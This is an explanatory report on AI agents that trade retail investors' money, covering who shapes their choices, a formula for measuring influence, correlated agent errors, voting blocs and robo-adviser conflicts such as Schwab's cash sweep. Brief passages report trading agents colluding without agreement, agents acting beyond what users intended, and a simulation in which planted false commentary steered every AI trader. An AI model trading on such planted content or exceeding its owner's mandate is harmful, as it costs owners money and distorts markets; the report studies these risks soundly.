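# Who Controls the Money That AI Agents Invest

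## How AI agents come to invest other people's money

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks with little or no human approval of each step. In investing, those tasks include reading market data, choosing securities and sending orders to a brokerage account. Automated trading is much older. *The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI agents in finance for the nonprofit FinRegLab, points to trading bots that have bought and sold within fixed boundaries for years. In 2026 several brokers let ordinary customers give a general-purpose model a goal in plain English and leave it to trade.

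The owner is the person or institution that puts up the money and bears the gains and losses. Several other parties shape what the agent buys. The platform (the broker, adviser or app through which the agent reaches the account) decides what the agent may do and sets the defaults that apply when the owner chooses nothing. A model provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic trains the model. Data companies supply the information, and someone writes the agent policy, which is the set of standing instructions, limits and goals that the agent follows. Many agents run on a few models and reach the market through a few platforms, so one firm's decision can shift many owners' money at once.

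### From an instruction to a purchase

An owner who wants to "invest $5,000 for retirement" might use the agents inside the app of Robinhood, a US broker popular with small investors. According to its September 29 announcement (Robinhood, 2026), the customer names the agent, opens a dedicated account and picks a model. The agent can spend only what is in that account, so moving $5,000 into it is the owner's first real decision. Robinhood draws up the list of models. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration for *Fortune* in which the list consisted of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

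The owner then types the four-word instruction, which leaves out nearly everything a human adviser would ask about, such as the owner's age, other savings and tolerance for losses. A robo-adviser, the older kind of automated service, collects these details with a questionnaire and then allocates the money among a few predefined funds. The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026) contrasts this with an AI agent, which has to interpret what the owner meant. The instruction is consistent with a retirement 35 years away, in which case the model will probably buy mostly shares, or with one five years away, in which case bonds make more sense.

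The model's training settles part of that interpretation, and so do the system prompts that AI products add to whatever the user types. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey written for economists, note that these prompts are generally hidden from the user. They compare the arrangement to an incomplete contract. Just as no contract can cover every contingency, a developer cannot fully specify what a model should aim for. Nor can an owner list a preference for every choice the agent might face, so the model fills in whatever the owner leaves open.

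The agent gets the data it needs to compare investments through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that connects AI applications to outside tools and information. Robinhood's agents start with the owner's portfolio and dozens of market data sources chosen by Robinhood, and the owner can subscribe to more. Nasdaq offers a measure of investor sentiment for $10 a month, and Quiver Quantitative tracks the trades of members of Congress for the same price. These sources affect which investments the agent considers. If a low-fee retirement fund appears in none of them, the agent can only find it in the model's memory. An agent that reads a feed of unusual options activity will probably find more reasons to trade than one that reads a table of fund fees.

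The agent policy also narrows the choice. An owner investing $5,000 might write a one-line policy, such as a ban on putting more than a tenth of the money into any single company, or might copy a stranger's strategy. Robinhood has announced a feature called Loops, which turns a strategy into a standing instruction that the agent carries out repeatedly. Under such an instruction, whoever wrote the policy keeps directing the money long after the owner stops paying attention.

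Suppose the agent chooses an exchange-traded fund that tracks the US stock market. It sends the platform a request with the fund's name, the amount and the type of order. The platform checks the request against its own rules and the owner's limits, asks for approval if the settings require it, and routes the order to a trading venue. The fund shares then appear in the account. The $5,000 normally goes to whoever sold those shares. The fund's manager earns a yearly fee on the holding, and the publisher of the index decides which companies the fund owns. Those companies receive nothing directly unless they are issuing new shares, though steady demand supports their share prices. Funds and companies can also influence the choice long before the order is placed, since the agent may read what they publish about themselves.

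A mistake anywhere along this chain leaves the owner with an investment that suits them badly. Hadfield and Koh argue that mistaken purchases by AI agents that shop for consumers can also harm everyone, by pulling prices away from what people want. This does not happen if every buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. But investment agents that share a model, data sources and defaults are unlikely to make independent mistakes. The News International reports that FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, has raised a similar worry about herding, because agents with the same training information could reach the same conclusion at the same moment.

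### Returns, choice and votes

A person who buys a share directly usually has the right to receive the returns, choose what to hold and when to sell it, and vote at the company's shareholder meetings. When that person delegates the investing, each of these rights can go to a different party.

In the example, the owner keeps the returns, less fees, and bears any loss. The agent and everyone who shaped its decision choose the fund, and the index publisher chooses the companies. The fund's manager ordinarily votes the shares for all the fund's investors. Had the agent bought shares in individual companies, the owner could have voted them through the broker. Nothing suggests that the agent would acquire those votes automatically. When Robinhood first admitted outside agents in May, it asked customers to authorize them to view account data and execute trades, and the authorization does not mention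 voting (Robinhood 2026). An owner can therefore give up the choice of investments and still hold the votes.

*The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), by the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means, is the classic account of such a split. They studied the 200 largest American companies outside finance and classed 44 percent of them, with 58 percent of the group's wealth, as under management control. Shareholdings in these companies were so scattered that no owner could dominate, and the managers in effect chose their own successors. Shareholders still had a claim on the profits and a nominal vote, and they could sell their shares and buy something else. An owner who uses an AI agent hands over that last decision too, so the separation that Berle and Means found inside the company now begins with the choice of which company to own. An agent is much easier to dismiss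 than a board was in 1932. Robinhood's customers can disconnect one with a single tap, but this is of little use to an owner who has not noticed a problem.

### How much a person still approves

Someone who asks a chatbot to recommend a fund and then places the order has taken advice. The recommendation may have determined the choice, but no money moves until the person acts. Under trade-by-trade approval, the agent prepares each order and waits for the owner to approve it. An agent can also trade without approval, within whatever limits apply, and the owner learns of each purchase afterward.

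The word "agent" can obscure the differences between these arrangements. Quick and colleagues found that firms sometimes use it for chatbots that give financial advice but cannot act on it. They sort true agents by ability: reactive agents respond to specific commands, proactive agents form their own strategies, and adaptive agents keep learning from results. Ability does not determine permission, so a crude bot may trade unsupervised while a very capable agent needs its owner's approval.

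The limits on AI agents have loosened quickly. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent in 2025, it required the user's approval for consequential actions such as purchases and had trained the agent to refuse bank transfers. By May 2026, Robinhood was warning customers that an outside agent might place orders "without your direct input on each transaction." Robinhood's built-in agents ask for approval of each trade unless the owner turns that setting off. According to The News International, FINRA has cautioned that agents may act beyond what the user intended and that their many-step reasoning is hard to audit.

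Approval can also mean less than it seems to. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole explained why in "Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" (1997), which separates the right to decide (formal authority) from effective control over decisions (real authority). In their model a superior and a subordinate must pick one of several projects, some of them so bad that neither would choose blindly. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. Each can raise the odds by working harder, at a cost. An informed superior picks their own favorite and gains *B*. If only the subordinate is informed, the superior accepts the subordinate's proposal and gains α*B*, where α, between 0 and 1, measures how well their interests match. Before the cost of effort, the superior can expect

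*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

The subordinate has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, even though the superior keeps the formal right to refuse throughout.

An owner who reviews an agent's trades on a phone is in the superior's position. If the owner forms an independent view of one proposed trade in ten, and the agent always has a proposal ready, the agent has real authority over the other nine. Accepting those nine is sensible as long as α is high, but the owner did not set α. It depends on the model, the platform's settings and whoever wrote the agent policy. Aghion and Tirole also found that close supervision has a drawback, because a subordinate who expects to be overruled puts in less effort. Software need not respond this way, so the main drawback of checking is the time it takes the owner. Most people who delegate do so to save time, so it is doubtful that many will check closely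 for long.

### How many people use them

Robinhood opened to outside agents on May 27, 2026, at first for stocks only. The crypto exchange Coinbase followed in June with Coinbase for Agents, which lets assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude trade and make payments from a customer's account within limits the customer sets. The German broker Scalable Capital has since opened its platform to the major assistants, which can analyze portfolios and initiate trades. According to Roberts, customers of eToro and Public can also connect their own agents.

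Customers need some technical confidence to connect an outside agent, but almost none to use the built-in agents that Robinhood announced in September. Roberts reported that all of the broker's roughly 29 million customers would have access starting that week, although Robinhood announced only that the agents were "coming soon to eligible U.S. customers." On the October 27 earnings call, chief executive Vlad Tenev told investors that customers could now use agents to trade inside the app, according to a Chinese translation, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026).

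Charles Schwab, a far larger broker, has been more guarded, and its approach shows that a platform's first power over an agent is to refuse it access. *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in October Schwab was testing a connection between traders' AI models and its own systems, starting with one model, which it barred from moving client funds. *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* (Cohen, 2026) reports that Schwab is also blocking agents that try to log in to accounts on clients' behalf. At the time of that report, general-purpose assistants such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots were pushing into consumer finance.

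By late September just over 150,000 Robinhood customers had opened agent accounts, about half a percent of the 29 million with access. The accounts start empty, and customers must choose to transfer money into them. On the October call Tenev said that agent accounts held more than $250 million. Robinhood's customers had $396 billion on the platform at the end of September, according to EconoTimes' *Robinhood Sets Revenue Record as Third-Quarter Profit Falls 14%* (2026), so agent accounts held about six cents of every $100. The $250 million works out to around $1,700 per account, or less if many more customers signed up in October.

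Robinhood says that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day. That figure is a poor guide to the number of trades, because using a tool can mean looking up a price or reading a portfolio. Roberts described the agents as "transacting" that often, which would mean almost 200 transactions a day for each of 150,000 accounts.

Growth may still be fast. Tenev said that growth in usage and trading was accelerating. A chief executive has an incentive to say this on an earnings call, but Robinhood's agent accounts did go from nothing to a quarter of a billion dollars in five months. The sum is still tiny compared with the world's capital. If all other platforms together held a hundred times as much, the total would be about $25 billion, while the world's listed shares are worth more than $100 trillion. These figures exclude money invested by people who ask an AI model what to buy and then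 place the order themselves. That money could be the larger amount, but it is hard to count because it sits in ordinary accounts.

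## How to measure who controls delegated money

A party's influence over delegated money is the amount that would go elsewhere if that party changed its input and all else stayed the same. Robinhood's customers hold about $250 million in agent accounts, but that total doesn't measure how much would go elsewhere if the model, the defaults or the data feeds changed. The dollar amounts, percentages and correlations in the worked examples below are illustrative round numbers, not estimates of any real market.

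### The influence formula

For a given change in one party's input,

influence = Σᵢ *M*ᵢ × ½ Σₖ |*w′*ᵢₖ − *w*ᵢₖ|.

The index *i* runs over the accounts, and *M*ᵢ is the money in account *i*. The index *k* runs over everything an account can hold, including cash. *w*ᵢₖ is the fraction of account *i* in investment *k* under the party's present input, and *w′*ᵢₖ is what that fraction would be after the change. The vertical bars give the size of each difference, whether it is a rise or a fall. The formula includes a half because every dollar that leaves one investment enters another, so the inner sum counts it twice. For example, if a $5,000 account goes from 60 percent shares and 40 percent bonds to an even split, each weight changes by 10 percentage points. Half the 20-point total is 10 percent of the account, so $500 has moved.

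Suppose that 10 million accounts hold $5,000 each, or $50 billion in all. One model provider serves 60 percent of them ($30 billion), and 70 percent of those owners keep the default portfolio ($21 billion). When the provider updates its model, the default portfolio shifts by 2 percentage points from a bond fund to a technology fund. The provider's influence is 2 percent of $21 billion, or $420 million, which is less than 1 percent of all the money even though the provider serves 60 percent of the accounts. Halving the number of owners who keep the default would reduce this figure as much as halving the provider's customers.

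The formula is closely related to "performative power," a measure of how far a digital platform can steer its users (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022, *Performative Power*). Performative power is the average difference between what each user does now and what that user would do if the firm changed its algorithm, calculated for the change with the largest effect. The influence formula weights users by their money and considers only one stated change, so the $420 million is a lower bound on what the provider could move. If the provider could replace the default portfolio entirely, it could redirect the whole $21 billion.

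A firm can measure its own influence by giving a new default to a random half of its customers. Outsiders can sometimes use a natural experiment instead. Hardt and colleagues reused a study of search advertising that compared advertisements on either side of a ranking cutoff. Moving an advertisement from the second position to the first raised clicks by 0.0048 per showing, or about 21 percent. This method doesn't require knowing what the search company was trying to achieve, and it would also work on a platform that lists funds in order.

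If the platform can override the provider's default, the same $21 billion counts toward the influence of both, so the parties' influence can add up to more than the total amount of money. Holding all else fixed ignores price changes. A $420 million purchase would barely move a giant company's share price, but it could sharply raise a small company's and change what everyone else does.

### Why a common shift matters more than individual error

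The formula adds up every deviation, including those that cancel out. If a million agents each put $500 in the wrong investments at random, half a billion dollars is misallocated, but the errors mostly offset one another. The effect on the market depends on the average deviation.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give the relevant formula. If *N* agents deviate from some target with standard deviation σ, and the average correlation between any two of them is ρ, then

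variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as agents are added. The second does not depend on *N* at all.

Suppose a million accounts hold $5,000 each, and the percentage held in stocks differs from what each owner intended with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If these errors are independent, their average has a standard deviation of 10/√1,000,000, or 0.01 points, which is $500,000 out of $5 billion. If the correlation between errors is 0.04, the standard deviation of the average is about 10 × √0.04, or 2 points, which is $100 million. Averaging 25 accounts with independent errors would also give 2 points.

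A correlation of 0.04 would be very hard to notice in any single account, because the shared part is only 4 percent of the variance. It is also low for AI models, since Ross and colleagues found a shared part of roughly half in their trading tests. A deliberate change to a default is even more uniform. If it shifts every account by 2 points in the same direction, the average also moves by 2 points, which is 200 times as far as independent errors of 10 points would move it.

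In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) reach a similar result for severe losses. They show that agents built on one model share a risk that adding more agents cannot reduce. Their argument is mathematical and its numbers are also illustrative, so it establishes that this shared risk exists but not how large it is.

### Blocs of votes

A 2-point shift in money has a 2-point effect, but a vote has only two outcomes, and a modest bloc can determine which. Suppose one firm votes 20 percent of a company's shares as a bloc, and 10,000 other holders have 0.008 percent each. If each of these holders tosses a coin to vote for or against a proposal, their votes nearly cancel. Their net margin, meaning shares in favor minus shares against, has a standard deviation of 0.008 × √10,000, or 0.8 percent of all shares. To defeat the bloc, they would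 need a margin of more than 20 percent against it, which is 25 standard deviations from an even split, so the bloc almost always decides the outcome.

Shareholders' votes are correlated, because they read the same news and many follow the same voting recommendations. Suppose that support among the small holders averages 50 percent but varies from one proposal to the next with a standard deviation of 10 points. This implies a correlation of only 0.04 between any two holders' votes, yet it raises the standard deviation of their net margin to 16 percent of all shares, from 0.8 percent if they voted independently. The bloc loses when more than 62.5 percent of the small holders' shares go against it, which happens about one time in ten if support follows a bell curve. About as often, the small holders agree with the bloc so strongly that its vote does not affect the result. The bloc's vote decides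 the remaining 79 percent of proposals. It would lose every time if the small holders reliably opposed it by 70 to 30.

In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) tested the coin-toss assumption on American and European elections and rejected it. If voters tossed coins, one person's chance of deciding an election among *n* voters would be proportional to 1/√*n*. In the data it was roughly proportional to 1/*n*, because large electorates split evenly much less often than coin tosses would. Political voters may be more or less alike than shareholders, but the finding is a good reason to distrust the figure of 25 standard deviations.

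Two standard indices of voting power differ mainly in what they assume about the other voters. The Banzhaf index treats every combination of the others' votes as equally likely and counts how often a voter can change the result. This is the coin-toss model, so the 20 percent bloc scores almost 1. The Shapley-Shubik index, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced in 1954 in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, places the voters in a random order and counts how often a given voter completes a majority. The bloc does so when the holders ahead of it own between 30 and 50 percent of all shares. Those holders are equally likely to own anything from 0 to 80 percent, so the bloc scores 20/80, or 0.25. It would get the same score if support among the small holders were equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, which makes lopsided votes common.

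*An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices* (Leech, 2002) compares the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices using shareholdings in 444 large British companies. It judges them against independent evidence about who controls companies, including Berle and Means's judgment that about 20 percent of the votes often gives working control when the other shares are scattered. At the insurer Sun Life, the largest holder had 22.2 percent and the next largest had 3.5 percent. The largest holder scored at least 0.98 on the Banzhaf index and 0.28 on the Shapley–Shubik index. At Liberty, the two largest holders each had about 22.6 percent. The largest holder's Banzhaf score there was only 0.20 to 0.23, while its Shapley–Shubik score was 0.25, hardly lower than at Sun Life.

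Leech concluded that the Shapley–Shubik index should be rejected for this purpose because it barely reflected the effect of a rival that clearly mattered. The index comes from a theory of how a winning coalition divides a prize, but shareholders voting on a merger are not dividing one. His results do not show that a 20 percent stake is usually enough for control. Among the 85 companies whose largest holder had between 20 and 30 percent, the median Banzhaf score was between 0.37 and 0.46, depending on how he treated the holdings too small to observe. Rival blocs matter a great deal for index funds because several large managers often hold stakes in the same company.

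### From influence to effective control

Effective control is influence that a party can deliberately direct and that owners cannot easily detect or undo. The provider may or may not have effective control of the $420 million.

Some parties move a lot of money with little discretion. An index fund manager buys billions of dollars of a company's shares because the index publisher lists the company, and cannot choose a different one. The influence formula should therefore include only changes the party is free to make. If a contract with the platform let the provider shift the default by at most half a point, the provider's influence would fall from $420 million to $105 million. A veto also gives limited discretion. Leech notes that the United States, with about 18 percent of the votes at the International Monetary Fund, could block decisions that needed an 85 percent majority but could not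 pass its own proposals. Charles Schwab's blocking of AI agents is a similar veto, since it stops their trades without choosing other investments for the clients.

Intent is harder to observe. A provider might retrain a model to write better code and find that the model has also become more likely to choose technology funds. The formula gives the same $420 million whether or not anyone at the company wanted this, just as performative power does not depend on a firm's aims. An accidental shift like this is influence without control, as long as the provider cannot predict the result. Once its staff have measured the shift, they can choose to keep it, and from then on the provider is directing the money even though it did not plan to. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later survey of this research, notes that the measure can assess what a platform could do as well as what it has done. A regulator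 could therefore assess a provider's power before any money has moved.

Whether owners can detect a shift depends mostly on how many accounts they can see. In the illustration, individual accounts deviate by 10 points for many reasons, so an owner can't detect a 2-point shift in one account. Comparing 400 accounts on the old default with 400 on the new one, on the same day, would reveal the shift fairly easily, because the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of only about 0.7 points. The platform and the provider have enough accounts to do this, but an owner has only one. Comparing accounts before and after the change would be less reliable, since news might have moved them all in the meantime. An outside researcher could ask both versions of a model the same question hundreds of times, but only if the provider kept the old version available. *AI Agents in Financial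 Markets* (Gong, 2026) treats this kind of visibility as separate from agents' autonomy and their reliance on shared suppliers. If anyone can test a dominant provider's changes, that provider has less effective control than a smaller one that can make changes unseen.

An owner who notices a shift may still not bother to leave. In the model of Hardt and colleagues, a firm's power over its users cannot exceed a limit proportional to how much better its service is than the alternatives. If two firms offer perfect substitutes, each firm's power can fall to zero. That result assumes that users always notice which firm is better and switch to it. Suppose the 2 points go into a fund that charges an extra half a percent a year. On a $5,000 account, the owner loses 50 cents a year on the $100 that moved, which is not worth a few minutes of attention. Across the 4.2 million accounts on the default,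 the fund's manager collects an extra $2.1 million a year. Moving to another broker does not help if its agents use the same model.

### When agents move together and nobody directs them

Agents can all sell on the same morning even when no party has changed anything. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026), a paper on AI wealth management, points to automated risk controls that cut holdings when markets become volatile. Many of these controls use similar risk models and respond to the same price swings, so their combined effect is a wave of selling, even if each owner chose a control sensibly.

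Measurements made in calm markets can miss the risk of joint drawdowns, when several firms suffer large losses together. In a simulation in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026), that risk rose from 39.2 percent in calm markets to 79.3 percent under stress, even though agents trained on overlapping data held similarly correlated positions in both. The paper also cites research in which independent trading agents learned to collude "without agreement, communication, or intent," so a high correlation between agents is weak evidence that anyone controls them. Moving together is also not always harmful. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, prices followed a share's true value more closely as AI traders replaced traders who acted at random.

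The benefit disappeared when every AI trader read the same false commentary. In each round, the researchers supplied eight messages claiming that the displayed estimate of the share's value was 25 to 30 percent too high. With only AI traders in the market, the average pricing error was five to seven times what random traders produced. The market had only one share and a few smaller or older models, so the multiple may not carry over to real exchanges. But the result shows how someone can direct market movements that nobody had been directing. Anyone who could place a story where most agents would read it would gain influence over their owners' money without touching a model, a platform or an account.

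An honest but mistaken rumor would produce the same pattern of trades. To show that a party was in control, an investigator would have to find an input that party could choose and show that the agents trade differently without it.

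## Robo-advisers: how defaults and conflicts of interest steer clients

Robo-advisers are easier to investigate than AI agents because they follow fixed rules. If a rule sends every cautious client's money into a particular fund, a regulator can find the rule, ask who wrote it and work out where the money would have gone otherwise. Robo-advisers have also handled far more money than AI agents. The five largest US services held $283 billion in 2020, up from $30.4 billion in 2015 (Reher and Sokolinski, *Robo Advisors and Access to Wealth Management*, 2024). The 2020 figure is more than a thousand times what Robinhood's agent accounts held in October 2026.

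### From questionnaire to portfolio

A robo-adviser begins with a questionnaire about the client's age, income, savings, plans for the money and likely reaction to a market fall. The firm chooses the questions and can leave out any whose answers would lose it business. For example, a firm that charges a percentage of assets has little reason to ask about credit card debt, because a client who paid that off first would have less to invest.

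The software then converts the answers into a risk score, such as 6 out of 10. There is no agreed method, so two careful firms could give the same person different scores. If a firm's cautious portfolios hold more cash, and its own bank takes that cash as deposits, the firm earns more when its scoring formula leans toward caution. Clients are unlikely to object, because a cautious portfolio seems prudent.

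Each score corresponds to a model portfolio, such as 60 percent shares, 30 percent bonds and 10 percent cash. Reher and Sokolinski studied Wealthfront, a robo-adviser that relied entirely on software and gave the same portfolio to all clients with the same demographic profile and attitude to risk. Its clients held less in shares as they got older and more if they were wealthier. When a firm edits one of these portfolios, it shifts the investments of every client assigned to it in the same direction at once.

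The firm also picks a fund for each part of the portfolio. Several nearly identical funds track large US companies, and the firm may prefer its own, or one whose manager pays it a share of the fees. A client with $60,000 in a fund that charges 0.15 percent a year instead of 0.05 percent pays an extra $60 a year.

The firm behind a robo-adviser decides how much of a client's account to hold in cash and where to keep it. The software then rebalances the account to maintain that share. Suppose a $100,000 account holds 10 percent in cash. If the client's shares and bonds rise by 20 percent, the account grows to $118,000 and the $10,000 in cash shrinks to 8.5 percent of it. To get back to 10 percent, the software sells $1,800 of investments and adds the proceeds to the cash. This looks like routine maintenance to the client, but if the firm's bank holds the cash, the bank gains $1,800 in deposits.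 A firm that earns money on each trade also gains by rebalancing more often than the client needs.

### The cost of idle cash

A robo-adviser can charge no fee and still be expensive. If the client's $10,000 in cash earns 0.5 percent a year when it could earn 4 percent elsewhere, it brings in $50 instead of $400. The client loses $350 a year, or 0.35 percent of the account. In general,

yearly cost = account × cash share × (return elsewhere − interest on the cash).

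Most robo-advisers charge about 0.25 percent, according to the adviser and blogger Michael Kitces, quoted in ThinkAdvisor (2022). The free account therefore costs $100 a year more than a typical paid account with no idle cash. At these interest rates, any cash share above about 7 percent costs more than the typical fee. The loss compounds. If the account would otherwise grow by 6 percent a year, losing 0.35 percentage points of that growth each year leaves it about $20,500 smaller after 20 years.

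In 2015 Charles Schwab launched a robo-adviser on this model, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, which charged no advisory fee. Schwab's bank lent out the clients' cash and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid them. In June 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment advisers, charged three Schwab subsidiaries over what they had told clients between March 2015 and November 2018. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab had told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined how much cash the portfolios held, but its own data showed that under most market conditions the cash would make clients less money for the same risk.

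Schwab's data showed that clients could have earned more without taking on extra risk. Holding risk equal matters because cash reduces losses when markets fall, so lower returns alone would not show that clients were worse off.

According to ThinkAdvisor's report on the SEC's order, every Schwab model portfolio held between 6 and 29.4 percent in cash. Schwab set these percentages in advance so that its bank would earn at least a minimum amount. Some advertisements implied that clients would end up with more money because they paid no fee, but Schwab's internal models showed that the cash would cost clients about as much as a fee whenever other assets, such as stocks, did better than cash.

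Without admitting or denying the findings, the subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million to harmed clients. This included a $135 million penalty and about $52 million in disgorgement (the surrender of improper gains) and interest. NYU Law's enforcement database lists the interest as $5.6 million, so the gains were roughly $46 million and the penalty was almost three times that. Kitces calculated that $187 million was a year's revenue on $75 billion of client assets at typical robo-adviser fees. In its *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC*, the company replied that the service had performed strongly for each portfolio's level of risk and benefited hundreds of thousands of people. Both accounts can be true, since a portfolio can do well and still earn less than it would have with less cash.

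If Schwab had set the cash share to zero, between 6 and 29.4 percent of each client's money would have gone into something else. This single setting gave Schwab a great deal of influence, close to effective control. Clients could see the cash in their accounts, but they would have needed the analysis that Schwab had not shared to learn what it was costing them. The SEC had fixed percentages and internal documents to work from, whereas an AI agent that chose a slightly different cash share for each owner would leave much less obvious evidence.

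Schwab has kept the arrangement and now discloses the conflict of interest. It tells clients in its *Schwab Intelligent Portfolios Sweep Program General Terms and Conditions* (2024) that the cash holding is mandatory and usually larger than in similar strategies, because the bank's revenue pays for the service. This is stronger than a default, since a client who doesn't want the holding has to leave the service.

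Schwab now sets the interest rate on clients' cash each month to match the yield on one of its money market funds, which hold short-term, low-risk debt. Its *Schwab Intelligent Portfolios Sweep Program* page lists the rate from June 1, 2026 as 3.21 percent. At that rate, a client with $10,000 in cash who could earn 4 percent elsewhere would lose $79 a year instead of $350. Schwab can change the terms on 30 days' notice.

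### Whether people stay with a default

A default affects where money goes only if people keep it. The best evidence on whether they do comes from retirement saving. In the classic study, published in 2001, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea examined a large American company that had begun to enroll new employees in its 401(k), the standard US workplace retirement plan, unless they opted out. Of the employees hired under the new rule, 86 percent took part, compared with 49 percent of those hired in the year before. The company's default was to put 3 percent of pay into a money market fund. Many employees kept both the rate and the fund, although few of those hired earlier had chosen that combination. Some saved less than they would have on their own.

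Later work found a much smaller effect on long-run savings. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrollment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. For each employee, they calculated the constant share of pay that would have produced the same savings by the time the employee left the firm. A projection from the first year of employment, which assumed that 85 percent of people would accept the automatic increases, gave an average gain of 2.6 percent of income. After accounting for what happened later, they found a gain of only 0.6 percent.

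Part of the difference arose because employees outside the automatic plans gradually raised their own contributions. Many workers also left before they had full rights to their employer's contributions, and those who left cashed out 42 percent of their balances. Employees accepted automatic increases less often than researchers had expected. Across 21 plans, 43 percent accepted the first increase and only 29 percent the third. The sample of nine firms was small, and acceptance was higher, at about 60 percent, in plans run by the fund company Vanguard. But when Choi and colleagues substituted Vanguard's rates, the estimated gain at firms with automatic increases rose by only 0.4 percent of income. The economist Alicia Munnell concludes in *How Much Does 401(k) Auto-Enrollment Help Workers Save for Retirement?* that the automatic features still help, but far less than their early advocates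 believed.

These results concern how much people save. Job changes and withdrawals explain much of the erosion, and neither shows that savers reconsidered which fund they were in. Sweden provides a larger test of whether savers do. In 2000 it launched the Premium Pension Plan, which let workers choose among more than 450 funds and put anyone who made no choice into a low-fee default fund that resembled a global index fund. In *When Nudges Are Forever* (2018), Henrik Cronqvist, Richard Thaler and Frank Yu analyzed the choices of all 7.3 million savers through 2016 and found that the default's effect had lasted for most of two decades and showed little sign of ending.

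In 2010, a rule change let the manager of Sweden's default fund borrow up to 50 percent of the fund's value to buy more shares. The fund could then hold about $150 of shares for every $100 of savings, so a 20 percent fall in the market would cost savers about 30 percent. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Policy Makers Should Nudge More*, very few savers left, even though the plan offered a fund almost identical to the old default. Some may have wanted the extra risk, but the small number who left doesn't show how many of the rest approved and how many never noticed. A model provider that updates the model behind an agent similarly changes what owners get after they have accepted it.

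Savers were also slow to leave funds they had picked themselves. In January 2017 journalists began to report self-serving deals at Allra, one of the plan's fund companies. In March Allra's auditor reported the company to the authorities. A month later, only 32 percent of the people who had been invested with Allra at the start of the year had left.

Advertising, however, could persuade savers to reject the default. In 2000, when the government was urging people to choose for themselves and fund companies were advertising heavily, 67 percent of savers rejected it. Only 18 percent of new savers did in 2001. The campaigns fell off after that year, and by 2016 the figure was 1 percent. The researchers caution against applying their results to every kind of default. Swedish workers had to take part in the plan, whereas a robo-adviser's clients sign up voluntarily and probably pay somewhat more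 attention.

### Retirement menus that favor the manager's own funds

Inertia costs savers more when the company that draws up the menu also sells some of the funds on it. A fund company often administers an American 401(k) plan and helps the employer choose its funds. In *It Pays to Set the Menu*, Pool, Sialm and Stefanescu (2015) tested whether these companies favored their own funds, using menus from regulatory filings for 1998 to 2009 that covered 2,494 plans with 9 million participants. The same fund often appeared both in plans run by its own company and in plans run by a competitor, so the researchers could compare how it fared in each.

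The bias was strongest for poorly performing funds. Among funds in the bottom tenth for performance over the previous three years, plans dropped 25.5 percent of outside companies' funds each year, but only 13.7 percent of the administrator's own. Among funds in the top tenth, plans dropped about 15 percent of each kind. When plans added funds, past performance also mattered less for the administrator's own. An outside fund in the top tenth was about eight times as likely to be added as one in the bottom tenth, but for the administrator's own funds, the top tenth were only about three times as likely to be added.

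Favorable private information looks like a poor explanation for why administrators keep their own weak funds on the menu. Over the following year, the administrators' own bottom-tenth funds that stayed on the menu underperformed by almost 4 percent, adjusted for risk and style, a loss of about $400 on a $10,000 holding. Outside funds with equally poor records did not significantly underperform.

Savers mostly did not avoid the favored funds, though doing so could have protected them. *Are 401(k) Investment Menus Set Solely for Plan Participants?* (2015), a shorter account of the research, reports that the administrators' own funds attracted 27 percent more new money than outside funds. The difference fell to 8 percent after excluding money that moved because of menu changes, so most of the advantage came from those changes. Savers also barely reacted to poor results. Among the administrators'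 own funds with below-median returns, a drop of 10 points in the performance ranking reduced new money by 1 percent.

The employer has a say in the menu, but its interests can differ from its employees'. Pool and colleagues point out that an employer may pay less for administration if it lets the administrator promote its own funds. Removing in-house funds would not make the menu neutral, because outside funds often pass part of their fees to the administrator. The paper cites a 2011 US Government Accountability Office report that found these payments ranged from 0.05 to 1.25 percent of the money invested, so an administrator could profit by favoring the outside funds that pay it more.

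The study covers older retirement plans, so its numbers may not apply to robo-advisers. But a robo-adviser has even more control over which funds its clients hold. A 401(k) saver who distrusts one fund can usually pick another from the menu, while a robo-adviser's client normally receives a finished portfolio.

### What clients gain

Clients would not necessarily do better investing on their own. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2019) studied a tool that an Indian brokerage offered its customers. After adopting the tool, customers who had been poorly diversified put more money into stocks, yet their portfolios became less volatile and earned better returns. In a 2018 version of the paper, diversification improved for customers who had owned fewer than 5 stocks but barely changed for those who had owned more than 10. Customers who adopted the tool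 traded more and had larger portfolios than those who did not, so the results may not apply to a typical customer.

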